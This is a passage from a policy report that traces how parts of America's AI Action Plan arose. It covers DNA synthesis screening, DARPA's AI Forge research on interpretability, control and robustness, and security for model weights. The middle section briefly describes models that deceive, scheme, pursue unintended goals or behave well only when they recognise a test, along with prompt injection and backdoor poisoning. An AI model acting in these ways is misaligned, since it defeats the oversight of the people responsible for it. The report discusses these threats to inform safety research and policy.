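| Enforcement replaces attestation | No | Yes, with penalties | Not requested | Not requested |
| Suppliers share data on suspicious customers | No | No | Not requested | Not requested |
| CAISI and security agencies build AI evaluations | No | No | Yes, with priority for the worst biological risks | Yes, through a stronger AISI |

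The first three rows describe policy that already existed, and the fourth comes from the May order. The two comments can therefore explain little apart from the evaluations, which Ball and several companies had also supported. The plan went further on enforcement than either organization had asked.

Both organizations also proposed measures that did not become actions. Carter and Teran recommended research on guardrails for AI tools trained on biological data and for AI agents that carry out laboratory work. They also wanted the United States to lead an international effort on screening. The plan's biosecurity paragraph says the country should work with allies so that they adopt such measures too, but none of the three actions covers this. The May order set a review at least every four years, instead of NTI's two-year schedule.

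The order concerns agencies that fund life sciences research, while the plan more broadly covers institutions with federal funding for "scientific research" of any kind. The plan's wording could therefore cover a university's DNA orders even if all its federal grants are in fields other than biology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which counted biosecurity among its proposals in the plan, made a similar proposal in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). It wanted the rule to cover entire institutions and all federal research funding related to DNA synthesis. But that document dates from July, when the plan was nearly finished, so the group could have influenced the wording only if it had made the same argument to officials earlier.

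### The Johns Hopkins claim

Soon after the plan came out, Hopkins went through its provisions one by one in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. She wrote that including the screening requirement was "one of our main recommendations for the AI Action Plan", and the Framework was indeed one of the four recommendations in the center's comment. She did not say that the center caused the provision, and she noted that its funding and enforcement elements mirror the May order.

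The May order is the best reason to think that the comment made little difference. The order had already committed the government to a stricter funding rule, so the plan's provision would have changed little even if the comment had led to it. If biosecurity groups had sent no comments in 2025, the plan might still have had about a 90% chance of including the rule. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether an AI document would have repeated a measure from an order on virology.

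The comment reached the White House seven weeks before Trump signed the May order, so it could in principle have influenced the order. But Hopkins and colleagues wanted the administration to reaffirm the Framework and grant a short extension, and it decided to replace the Framework instead. They also submitted the comment to the AI consultation, while the order came from officials concerned with pathogen research.

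The provision also had support in Congress, so it did not depend on one center. In its July 2025 recommendations, Americans for Responsible Innovation said the funding requirement had bipartisan support among lawmakers, and cited an effort in both chambers, led by Representative Julia Brownley, to set biosecurity guardrails for DNA research. The group wanted Congress to write the rule into law so that a new administration could not undo it.

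Companies that already screened orders also wanted a rule. Hopkins and colleagues reported that the trade association had "enthusiastically supported" screening measures, and that its members included Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Thermo Fisher's gene synthesis divisions. These companies bear costs that less careful competitors avoid, so a general requirement would help them commercially. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the policy's momentum to a rare combination of bipartisan security concerns, industry support and biosecurity incidents. She also lists regulatory capture as a risk, since companies that help write the rules may shape them to suit themselves.

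Specialists had much more influence before 2025. Advisers and researchers had argued for screening since the 2000s, and the companies had shown that it was practical. By 2023 officials could put a fairly developed system into Biden's order, and Parker's order then had a Framework to revise. Without those two decades of work, the chance of a federal screening rule in the plan might have been about 30%, although Parker's interest in laboratory safety and the COVID-19 pandemic could have produced something similar. Most of the people who did this work were biosecurity experts worried about misuse of biology, and many started long before language models could help anyone in a laboratory.

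### Where the data sharing came from

The second action has no counterpart in the May order or in the two comments. Hopkins says in her guide that data sharing was one of the center's main recommendations for the new Framework, a separate process from the plan's consultation. She does not say when the center made the recommendation. If it was between May and July 2025, the center was writing to the same office that was finishing the plan, and its proposal could easily have reached Ball.

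Hopkins reads the provision as an answer to split orders. The 2024 Framework did not fully address these, so a supplier had no way to know whether a harmless-looking fragment would fit together with fragments ordered from other companies. She proposes that NIST appoint an outside body to run a database. Suppliers would report possible split orders and other suspicious behavior to that body, which would look for combinations that could make a dangerous sequence. Suppliers would have no direct access to the database, so they could not see what their rivals' customers were buying. The system would probably need money from Congress.

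The plan refers to customers, which suggests something simpler, such as a warning when a buyer refused by one company tries another. Such a system would need names and reasons for refusal, while Hopkins's database would need to analyze the sequences. The plan leaves the choice to the meetings that OSTP is supposed to convene.

The idea of sharing customer data may well be older than the plan. In February 2025, five months before the plan, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium published *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem*, which includes the Bioeconomy Information Sharing and Analysis Center in its list of terms. People in the field were therefore already thinking about an existing center for sharing threat information. The entry does not show that the report proposed sharing customer data, and nobody has publicly identified who first proposed it.

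Outside specialists are more likely to have influenced this action than the other two. It is technical, and it solves a problem that few officials would have noticed on their own. Its similarity to the Johns Hopkins recommendation is hard to explain by a presidential order or existing practice. But suppliers could have suggested it just as easily, since they knew from experience that they could not see one another's orders.

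### Fifteen months late

OSTP missed the 3 August 2025 deadline. ASPR announced on its web page that agencies would revise or replace the 2024 Framework, and promised an update when the new one was available. Meanwhile, researchers and suppliers had only the old Framework. The stricter standards it had scheduled for 13 October 2026 came due before the government published a replacement.

Staff losses probably contributed to the delay. STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns, officials say* (2025) reported a week after the plan came out that Parker had resigned in July 2025. Katherine Eban, who wrote the article, said in a post quoted in hogvet51's *Federal Infrastructure Devoid of Pandemic Preparedness* that Parker's office now had no leader and no staff. The National Security Council's biosecurity directorate had one part-time employee. A year later, The Philadelphia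 Inquirer (2026) cited three former officials who said that at times nobody at the White House had worked solely on biosecurity.

The plan did not speed up the work, although its first action depended on the new Framework. The gain-of-function policy required by the same order was also late. It was due in early September 2025, but the White House released it on 28 July 2026 (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Because the whole order was moving slowly, officials probably had not singled out DNA screening for neglect.

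While they waited, supporters turned to Congress. On 3 June 2026 an open letter called for a law to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory. Its signatories included life scientists, security experts and former White House officials, according to GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's announcement of the letter (2026) also lists as signatories the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The foundation, a think tank where Ball worked after leaving the White House, helped organize the letter.

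AI companies stood to benefit from screening, because it is a safeguard outside their own products that someone else pays for. The letter nevertheless warned that AI might "meaningfully erode" the knowledge barriers that had kept biological weapons out of reach. Three weeks later, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia quoted that warning in a letter to Kratsios about AI and the trade in synthetic DNA (Ossoff's letter of June 2026).

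### The policy of November 2026

The White House finally issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another grant recipient, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from "Adherent Suppliers". According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years to qualify.

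The largest change is that verification replaces attestation. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test screeners and suppliers with simulated attacks. According to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research organizations, HHS will publish the list of approved suppliers in coordination with the Agriculture Department. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. The penalties are the same as in the May order.

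The 2024 Framework was already a condition of funding on paper, so *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in Science, overstates the change by describing the policy as making a voluntary practice mandatory for the first time. Drew Endy of Stanford, quoted in the article, described the advance more precisely as a move from voluntary compliance to verification.

The same article reports several objections. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but pointed out that someone could buy many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and assemble them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, so the many machines already in laboratories remain open to misuse. The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks but does not require them. Gronvall also warned that people can alter existing DNA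 without ordering a synthetic sequence. She wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

Esvelt's objection applies to the plan's second action. A mechanism for suppliers to compare orders might catch a buyer who spread fragments among them, as Hopkins had hoped. But in NTI's account of the policy, verified screeners and suppliers report to federal authorities such as the FBI, with no exchange among suppliers. A screener serving several suppliers might notice related orders, but only those long enough to need screening. The government has therefore adopted most of the plan's first action and little of its second.

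The policy's scope is also narrower than the plan proposed. Like the May order, it applies to life sciences funding, while the plan referred more broadly to scientific research. The May order is also the policy's legal basis. Together, these facts suggest that the policy was written to carry out that order, with little attention to the plan.

As of early December 2026, the government was not yet enforcing the purchasing rule. The policy takes effect in phases over 340 days and will be fully in force in October 2027, about two and a half years after the deadline the Biden-era Framework set for researchers. Before then, NIST must write standards and verify screeners, and its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Endy doubted whether the money would arrive in time. If NIST falls behind, researchers may have few approved suppliers, and the government may have to choose between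 delaying the rule and disrupting research.

### Buyers without federal money

The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals. Agencies are supposed to implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found nothing in it that would bring this about. Suppliers with both covered and private customers may decide to screen everybody, since running two systems is awkward, but suppliers with only private customers have little reason to start screening.

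The day after the policy came out, the biosecurity group Sentinel Bio restated its goals for 2030 in Monrad and colleagues' *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026). It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. It also wants to keep would-be attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. A public list of approved suppliers could undermine that last goal, because it would help people work out which companies are not on it.

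Two bipartisan bills would cover the rest of the market, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. Members introduced the House bill on 31 August 2026, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). NTI wants Congress to combine the two into a law covering every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, whoever the buyer is. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years, the schedule NTI asked for in its 2025 comment. NTI is aiming for the next Congress, which begins in January 2027, when sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills.

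## Research on interpretability, control and robustness

The Action Plan's section "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs" concerns methods that scientists have yet to develop, whereas testing models and screening DNA orders rely on existing ones. Of all the plan's provisions, this one is closest to the work that safety researchers do.

### What the three fields study

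A language model produces each answer by doing arithmetic with its weights. Its developers choose the training data and procedure, but they don't write the rules the model follows. Interpretability researchers try to work out those rules. One approach is to find the parts of a model that are active when it gives a certain answer, then alter them and see whether the answer changes.

The second step matters because a part can be active without causing anything. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for universities that want to join the research program the plan led to, notes that many current methods show only a correlation. Someone who relies on a model in a crisis needs to know which internal mechanism produces a decision and how it will behave under stress. Other researchers study a model only through its behavior, which may be the sole option for people who cannot see inside it.

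Control means keeping an AI system's actions within limits set by people, and being able to correct or stop the system if it exceeds them. This is harder with agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves and use tools such as a web browser. An agent may exceed these limits because its instructions were poor, because it encountered a situation unlike its training, or because it learned a goal its makers never intended.

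Robustness is a system's ability to resist inputs designed to mislead it. In an experiment published in 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier misclassified it as a speed limit sign. A language model has a similar weakness if an instruction hidden in an email can make it leak the user's files. Attackers can also corrupt the training data, and DARPA warns that a very small number of altered files may be enough to plant a backdoor.

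Progress in one field can help the others, since a system is easier to correct when its reasoning is visible. But a model that resists every attack could still reliably pursue the wrong goal.

### The plan's argument

America's AI Action Plan argues that poorly understood AI systems are hard to trust where lives are at stake, so breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness would let the country use AI more fully in "high-stakes national security domains".

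CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated copy of the plan, reproduces the section's three actions:

- DARPA leads a technology development program in the three fields, with CAISI and NSF.
- The next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which guides federal research on AI, gives them priority.
- The Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, CAISI, NSF and universities hold a hackathon, at which academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security vulnerabilities.

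The section justifies this research by its military and security uses. It does not mention the danger that a capable system might escape its operators' control or work against them, which is the main reason many safety researchers entered these fields. A general who wants a dependable targeting system and a researcher who fears a deceptive model need many of the same tools, but they would probably disagree about what to do if those tools were never developed. The researcher might want to delay the most powerful systems. None of the section's three actions would delay the use of AI until the research is done.

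Caleb Withers of CNAS welcomed the plan's section because he thought the armed forces and intelligence agencies should tell the market that they need understandable and reliable systems. The Institute for Law & AI thought each of the section's three actions would probably help make frontier AI more secure.

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made an argument closer to that of safety researchers. Its article *America's AI Action Plan: What to Watch* (2025) said that research had found deception and scheming in language models, and stressed that this evidence did not come from "AI doomers". It called the plan's response modest and argued for a dedicated national effort. The article appeared too late to have influenced the plan, but it shows that concern about deceptive models extended beyond safety groups by the time the plan came out.

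### What the government had already funded

DARPA had worked on two of the three subjects for years. Its Explainable AI program ran from about 2017 to 2021 and paid research teams to build systems that could give reasons for their decisions. DARPA wanted soldiers to be able to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" artificial partners, almost the same motive as the plan's. In a 2021 retrospective, the program's managers reported that users preferred systems that explained themselves, but that the explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to help.

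Most of that work came before today's chatbots and concentrated on explanations that people would find useful. But an explanation can be useful, or at least convincing, without identifying the true cause of what a system did. The AI Forge guide is more careful about this, warning that software that automatically explains models could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead people to trust a system too much.

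In 2020, DARPA started Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, a program that studied defenses against tricks like the altered stop sign and released free software for testing them. In 2024 it started AI Quantified, which looks for mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do. An official who wanted an agency to lead research on dependable AI for the military would have thought of DARPA without outside advice.

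NSF's main precedent was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a program of about $20 million that it launched in 2023 with partial funding from Open Philanthropy, the AI safety funder now called Coefficient Giving. The call for proposals covered methods for inspecting a model's internal logic to find behavior that ordinary tests would miss. NSF announced the first grants, worth $10.9 million, that autumn. NSF was a natural partner for the plan's program partly because philanthropists worried about AI had helped it enter the field.

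Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, NSF and several other agencies to prioritize research on AI safety, and it listed interpretability as one possible subject.

The Obama administration published the first R&D Strategic Plan in 2016, with passages on explaining AI systems, securing them against attack and "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". Trump's first administration kept these subjects in its 2019 update. Lynne Parker, who ran OSTP while the Action Plan's public comments came in, had helped lead work on the 2016 version. The idea that the federal research strategy should cover these fields was therefore familiar in Trump's White House.

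These precedents make an interpretability program much less surprising, but they don't explain why the drafters chose it. The administration was cutting research budgets and cancelling programs, and several Biden-era themes disappeared, so someone must have thought this one deserved its own section.

### Who asked for a program

Ball is the obvious candidate, since he had already called for study of interpretability and alignment, the field that tries to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, in a November 2024 essay. But he didn't propose giving the work to DARPA in either that essay or his policy agenda.

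That idea appeared in the memo by Miles Brundage and colleagues. Ball probably knew the memo, since its acknowledgments thank him. Of the known documents, it most closely matches the plan's choice of lead agency, but this is weak evidence of influence because DARPA was an obvious choice.

Interpretability research had general support in the public comments, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) later listed it among the proposals it had shared with the administration. The national security section of its comment, ARI (2025), argued that the danger of someone using AI against the United States grows as the technology improves. It predicted that frontier models would probably be able to design devastating cyberattacks or help make deadly pathogens within a few years, and that hostile governments would try to steal the models. ARI's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, published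 after the plan, extended the security argument from the people who might misuse or steal models to the models themselves, calling their opacity "a serious national security risk".

That article describes the plan as a call for "major investment" in the three fields. The plan contains no money for them, so the description reflected a hope that Congress and the agencies would fund the research.

Anthropic runs one of the largest interpretability teams in the industry, but its March comment did not make interpretability a priority. The comment's six headings were testing for national security risks, export controls, the security of AI companies, energy, government use of AI and the technology's economic effects.

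At least one detailed proposal came about two months after Ball's draft. The Federation of American Scientists published *Accelerating AI Interpretability to Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* in June 2025. The title shows that advocates had learned to present the subject in terms the administration liked. The paper urged the government to invest in interpretability research, make agreements with AI developers and favor interpretable systems in federal purchasing. The plan includes no preference for interpretable systems.

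### Amodei's essay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "The Urgency of Interpretability" in late April 2025. He argued that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand the AI they build, and that they are right to be. He described a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of models, and set a goal for Anthropic's tools to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

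His evidence included an experiment at Anthropic in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This showed that the tools could help investigators find a flaw they knew existed, which is easier than checking a model that may have none.

Amodei also wrote that organizations avoid AI in safety-critical and high-stakes financial work because nobody can set firm limits on its errors. The plan makes a very similar argument, but about defense instead of finance.

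Amodei's essay is unlikely to have inspired the section, because Ball had most of a draft by about the time the essay appeared and already supported the research. The essay could have influenced the wording during clearance, or given a nervous official a respectable reason to approve the section. Amodei also didn't ask for a federal research program. He wanted companies, universities and nonprofits to do more interpretability work, and the government to require companies to disclose their safety practices and to keep strict controls on chip exports to China.

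The two arguments also predate 2025. In 2016, DARPA justified its Explainable AI program by pointing out that machines' inability to explain their decisions limited their military value. Ball could have taken the reasoning from DARPA, Amodei or dozens of other sources, and the resemblance is not enough to tell which.

### How "AI control" entered the plan

Interpretability and robustness were established academic subjects long before the plan, but "AI control" is a more distinctive phrase. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the term "control problem" for the problem of keeping a machine much more intelligent than people from acting against their interests. *AI Control*, published in December 2023 by Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, mostly at the nonprofit Redwood Research, used "AI control" for safety measures that should work even if a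 model deliberately tries to defeat them. By early 2025 safety researchers commonly used the phrase in this narrower sense.

The plan never defines control, and people have read the word differently. The House Science Committee took it to mean human control over AI systems, which is close to Bostrom's concern. DARPA defines it as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which covers much of what safety researchers call alignment. The plan's phrase "AI control systems" could also refer to ordinary control engineering, the kind used in autopilots and thermostats.

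The term "use control" in the hackathon action probably has a different origin. The Pentagon and the Energy Department have long used it for measures that let authorized people use a nuclear weapon and stop everyone else from doing so. Both departments are listed as organizers, and an agency may well have supplied the phrase during clearance.

There is no public account of who put "AI control" into the draft. Ball is the most likely person, since he had followed arguments among safety researchers for years. In 2024 he had paired interpretability with alignment, and the plan pairs it with control. "Control" sounds military and lacks the associations that would have made "alignment" awkward in this document. The free speech section uses "alignment" for Chinese models that repeat Communist Party talking points, and the word was also associated with companies shaping what their models may say,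 which the administration called ideological bias.

Of the terms interpretability, control and robustness, "control" owes the most to safety researchers. It is hard to imagine a White House document before 2023 naming "AI control" beside interpretability.

If safety groups had sent no comments in 2025, there is perhaps an 85% chance that the plan would still have recommended research of this kind, because its author wanted the research and DARPA could run it. If nobody had ever worked on AI safety as a separate field, the chance of a section on explainable and robust AI might have been about 60%, since the military had its own reasons to pay for both. The chance that the section would also have covered control might have been only 15% to 20%.

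### AI Forge

DARPA and the partners named in the plan carried out the first action under the name AI Forge. The guide quotes the plan's sentence about the program and gives its page number. The Action Plan's influence is easier to see here than in government testing, where the June 2026 order passed over the agency the plan had put in charge.

In January 2026, six months after the plan came out, eight frontier AI companies met chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies to agree on the most important problems. DARPA says it also drew on conversations with the people who wrote the plan. On 1 June it released the guide, which lists five research challenges in each of the three fields, and promised to revise it every six months.

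The guide argues that the government should pay for this research because companies neglect problems with no immediate commercial payoff. It says these include the military's need for systems that can act faster than people can supervise, work with old equipment and pass strict certification. This is plausible for certification and old equipment, but less convincing for interpretability in general, where companies do some of the leading research.

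The guide's list of dangers is much longer than the plan's. It includes models that learn goals their operators did not intend, and models that behave well in a test because they recognize it as one. DARPA wants researchers to look for deception and for goals that drift over time, and to estimate the chance of rare catastrophic failures. One passage is about an automated scientist that "exhibits rogue behavior". Another describes the research as groundwork for keeping "meaningful human control" over more capable future systems.

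Safety researchers have worried about all of these problems for years, but the plan's section mentions none of them. The plan used a justification that nobody in the administration was likely to oppose, and the program's technical staff then interpreted its three terms broadly. DARPA credits the list to the workshop, the people who wrote the plan and its partner agencies, without saying who suggested which problem. The frontier companies are one likely source, since several employ safety researchers. Some of the safety community's influence on this provision may therefore have come after the White House published it.

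Parts of the guide would trouble many safety advocates. One challenge concerns systems that keep learning while soldiers use them. The guide says the operational benefits outweigh the risks, and calls for research to make such systems secure. But a system that keeps changing may no longer match the version that evaluators tested. The guide doesn't discuss whether armed forces should do without such systems until the research succeeds.

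One request from a safety-minded group did match a later challenge. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) responded to the plan in July 2025 by asking for research on interactions among several AI agents, especially on problems that industry neglects. The 2026 guide includes a challenge on groups of agents that must keep working together after an attacker has taken over some of them. Many other groups were interested in this too, so the match doesn't show that DARPA took the idea from IAPS.

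A post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, shared the call for participants under the title *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. The people who posted it called the program a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military systems.

### Terms and progress

AI Forge funds university-led projects lasting up to a year. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the request for information published with the guide, put the size of a project at $750,000 to $3 million or more and expected several awards a year. Each university could send only one response. DARPA also expected to limit the leading roles on each team to American citizens and permanent residents, which would exclude a large share of AI researchers. It prefers permissive open-source licenses for the results, so any researcher or company could use them.

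The nonprofit Riverside Research administers the forum that connects universities, companies and agencies. In the first round, a university could submit one proposal addressing one challenge, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, which runs the forum's online platform. Riverside Research passes the proposals to a governing council, which invites some teams to present their ideas at a pitch day before it chooses the winners. The first round capped a project's budget for staff, travel and overhead at $1.5 million. Teams estimate their computing costs separately, so a project could be worth more than the cap.

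Nearly 130 universities and other academic institutions answered DARPA's request, and the agency says on its *AI Forge* program page that this "validates" nationwide demand. The responses are weak evidence of such demand, because they were short and free to submit and gave universities a chance at federal money. They do show that the program had enough interested researchers to choose from.

By August 2026 the first round had closed to applicants. GovSignals then listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. In October, DARPA's page did not list the winners or give a total budget. A list of challenges for the second round had appeared by then, and GovSignals promised a schedule for 23 October. The new list adds a fourth heading, "AI Assurance", on how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. Under the control heading, it includes a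 challenge on autonomous research and experimentation, in which an AI system might work unsupervised for a long time.

### The R&D plan and the hackathon

The second action depended on a document that OSTP was already preparing. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* reports that OSTP asked the public between 29 April and 29 May 2025 how to rewrite Biden's 2023 version. OSTP received 333 usable responses and said it would also consider the comments on the Action Plan. Biden's version had mentioned existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities). In its request, OSTP asked how a new strategy could make the United States the "unrivaled world leader in AI".

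Progress after that was slow. When the House Science Committee prepared its hearing in January 2026, it listed only one step toward the new strategy, the request for comments. In March, NITRD still described the strategy as forthcoming. It is unclear whether OSTP has finished it since, and even a finished strategy would only guide spending.

An earlier model for the hackathon was "Hack the Pentagon", a competition that began in 2016. The trade publication Breaking Defense explains that such events invite outsiders to attack a system without damaging it and report what they find. It is unclear whether the agencies have organized the plan's hackathon. AI Forge doesn't replace it, since that program funds research projects chosen through a competition of ideas.

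### The money

DARPA has committed staff, a contractor and a budget to AI Forge, so the first action has produced a real program, but the sums are small. If "several" awards means five a year, each at the first round's cap, they would total $7.5 million a year, plus the cost of computing. NSF's 2023 safety program was worth about $20 million, and NSF's *Super Intelligence* puts the agency's total AI spending at more than $700 million a year. The five projects would equal about 1% of that total.

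It is also hard to tell how much of the money the plan added. DARPA regularly starts new programs as old ones end, and its earlier programs on explanation and robustness had finished by 2025. Without the plan, the agency might have spent a similar amount on related work, though probably without CAISI and perhaps without a research agenda on control.

A larger relabeling came in September 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". NSF has since been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its public communications.

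## Protecting models, data centers and chips from adversaries

Research on interpretability and control helps the people who run a model keep it within limits, but anyone who steals the model can run it elsewhere without its developers' safeguards. The Action Plan calls on agencies to help AI companies defend themselves against hackers and insiders, and it recommends technical standards for data centers where the government uses AI on secret data. It also suggests exploring whether features of advanced chips could be used to confirm that the chips are not in a country barred from having them, because a rival that cannot copy an American model can still train its own with enough American chips.

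### What a thief would take

Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips, but the resulting files, called weights, may fit on a few hard drives. An attacker could break into the company's network, bribe an employee, or tamper with equipment before it reaches the building. Companies can keep fewer copies of the weights and give fewer people access to them. They can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that store the weights, a measure Anthropic announced in May 2025. For example, if the weights took up one terabyte and the only route out carried 10 megabits per second, copying them would take more than nine days, giving the company time to notice.

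Safety advocates worry about model theft partly because a thief can remove a model's safeguards and use it to plan a cyberattack or a biological attack. They also worry that theft would discourage caution, since a company gains little by delaying a dangerous model if a rival already has a copy. Security officials are more concerned about losing the country's lead. Both groups want the same security measures, but the plan gives only the officials' reason for them.

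The plan also encourages companies to publish open models, whose weights anyone can download, but leaves the decision to them. Its section on theft therefore helps only companies that want to keep their weights secret.

### RAND's security levels

The best-known study of the problem is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues published in May 2024 at RAND, a research organization that has worked for the Pentagon since the 1940s. They listed 38 ways to attack a model's weights and defined five security levels, based on which attackers each should probably stop.

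| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
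| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

An operation at level five may cost 100 times as much as one at level four. Nevo and colleagues thought defending against a level-five operation would take much more investment over several years. A company would probably also need the government's help, because it can't easily learn on its own what a foreign intelligence service can do.

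RAND was an established defense institution with ties to the AI safety community. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, gave it more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Safety advocates therefore deserve some credit for the study, although it is about ordinary espionage.

A month later Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling future superhuman systems, brought the argument to a much wider audience with his essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that AI companies treated security as an afterthought and were in effect handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party. In the short run he worried most about algorithmic secrets, the methods that let a company train a better model with the same chips. An employee can take those to a competitor without copying a file. Ivanka Trump, the next president's daughter, recommended the essay on social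 media in September 2024.

The plan's wording fits Aschenbrenner's broad idea of theft better than RAND's focus on weights. In the text reproduced by AGORA, the section on AI companies refers to risks to their "talent, intellectual property, and systems". But the FBI had long warned companies about the theft of trade secrets, so officials could have written that phrase without his essay.

### From Biden's orders to the plan

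The White House was working to protect model weights before either text appeared. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised Biden they would invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. His executive order that October required developers of the most powerful models to report how they protected the weights.

Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 made gathering intelligence on foreign operations against American AI companies a top priority. It also directed agencies to give developers timely warnings about hackers and spies. In January 2025, he signed Executive Order 14141, which put security conditions on companies that built AI data centers on federal land. The Commerce Department's rule on chip exports, published the same week, also required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models.

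The Trump administration abandoned the measures that put duties on companies. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the export rule, and Trump revoked order 14141 on the day the plan came out. The memorandum's instruction to help AI companies remained, and the plan's action on protecting them resembles it.

In its March 2025 comment, Anthropic had also asked for secure channels between AI companies and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances for company staff, and new security standards for AI infrastructure. Google wanted companies and intelligence agencies to work together. Ball had proposed standards for protecting model weights in his November 2024 agenda.

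Security agencies had their own reasons for wanting to protect AI. The National Security Agency opened an AI Security Center in 2023, and in April 2024 it and allied agencies published advice that included protecting model weights. In March 2024 the Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

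Because the provision had so many sponsors, there was perhaps a 95% chance that it would have appeared without safety groups' comments. If their earlier work on model theft had also been absent, the chance might have been 85%. Advocates could add precision, such as a target level of security for the most capable models, but the plan sets no such target for private companies.

Janet Egan of CNAS welcomed the provision because companies alone lack the threat intelligence to respond properly to sophisticated adversaries. She wanted the help to reach owners of AI data centers too, and thought the government might eventually need mandatory rules. The plan lets each company decide how much to protect itself, and a company may spend too little because a theft would also harm people who are not its customers.

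### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Physical security and staff checks don't prevent this, because the rival needs only user accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

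The government's response to distillation has matched the plan's cooperative approach. In April 2026 Kratsios issued a memorandum on distillation by foreign companies, promising to share information with American developers and help them develop defenses. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported. The plan probably had little influence on these steps, since it does not mention distillation and David Sacks had publicly accused DeepSeek of it in January 2025, six months before the plan came out.

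Warnings can help companies spot suspicious accounts, but distillation is hard to separate from ordinary use because every paying customer receives the model's answers. Protection against distillation is therefore weaker than it would be for weights, which a company doesn't need to share.

### Data centers for government secrets

The plan's section on high-security data centers recommends two actions. Security agencies and NIST would write technical standards with industry, and agencies would make more use of classified computing for AI. The standards might cover, for example, who may enter a building, where its equipment comes from and how its computers connect to the outside world. A company would have to meet the standards to run models on secret data for the government.

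Ball told Statecraft that the standards apply only to data centers under contract to the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, not to private ones. The government already had rules for such facilities, so the choice was to improve them or throw them out. Some people had told Ball that private data centers might be safer than classified ones, because government standards go out of date and following them becomes box-checking. Ball said he had opinions on this but did not share them.

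The section requires these facilities to withstand the most capable nation-states, which is close to RAND's definition of level five. This requirement is the part of the plan closest to the safety community's work on model theft. The plan also invites federally funded research centers to help, and RAND runs several of them. Still, anyone who protects military secrets has to plan for the strongest foreign states, and nobody has said where the requirement came from.

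The agencies had a practical need for the standards. In 2024 Microsoft built a version of GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies that was cut off from the internet, and officials expected to use AI on far more secret material. Even without safety advocates, there was perhaps an 85% chance that the plan would have recommended such standards. The advocates' best argument for caring about the standards is that if the government learned how to protect a model from a hostile state, AI companies could copy the methods for their own most dangerous systems.

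It is unclear whether the agencies have finished the standards, and they may keep parts of them secret. Ball called building a high-security data center "very tough", politically and technically, and thought a scheduled visit by the president or the defense secretary might create the urgency to get it done.

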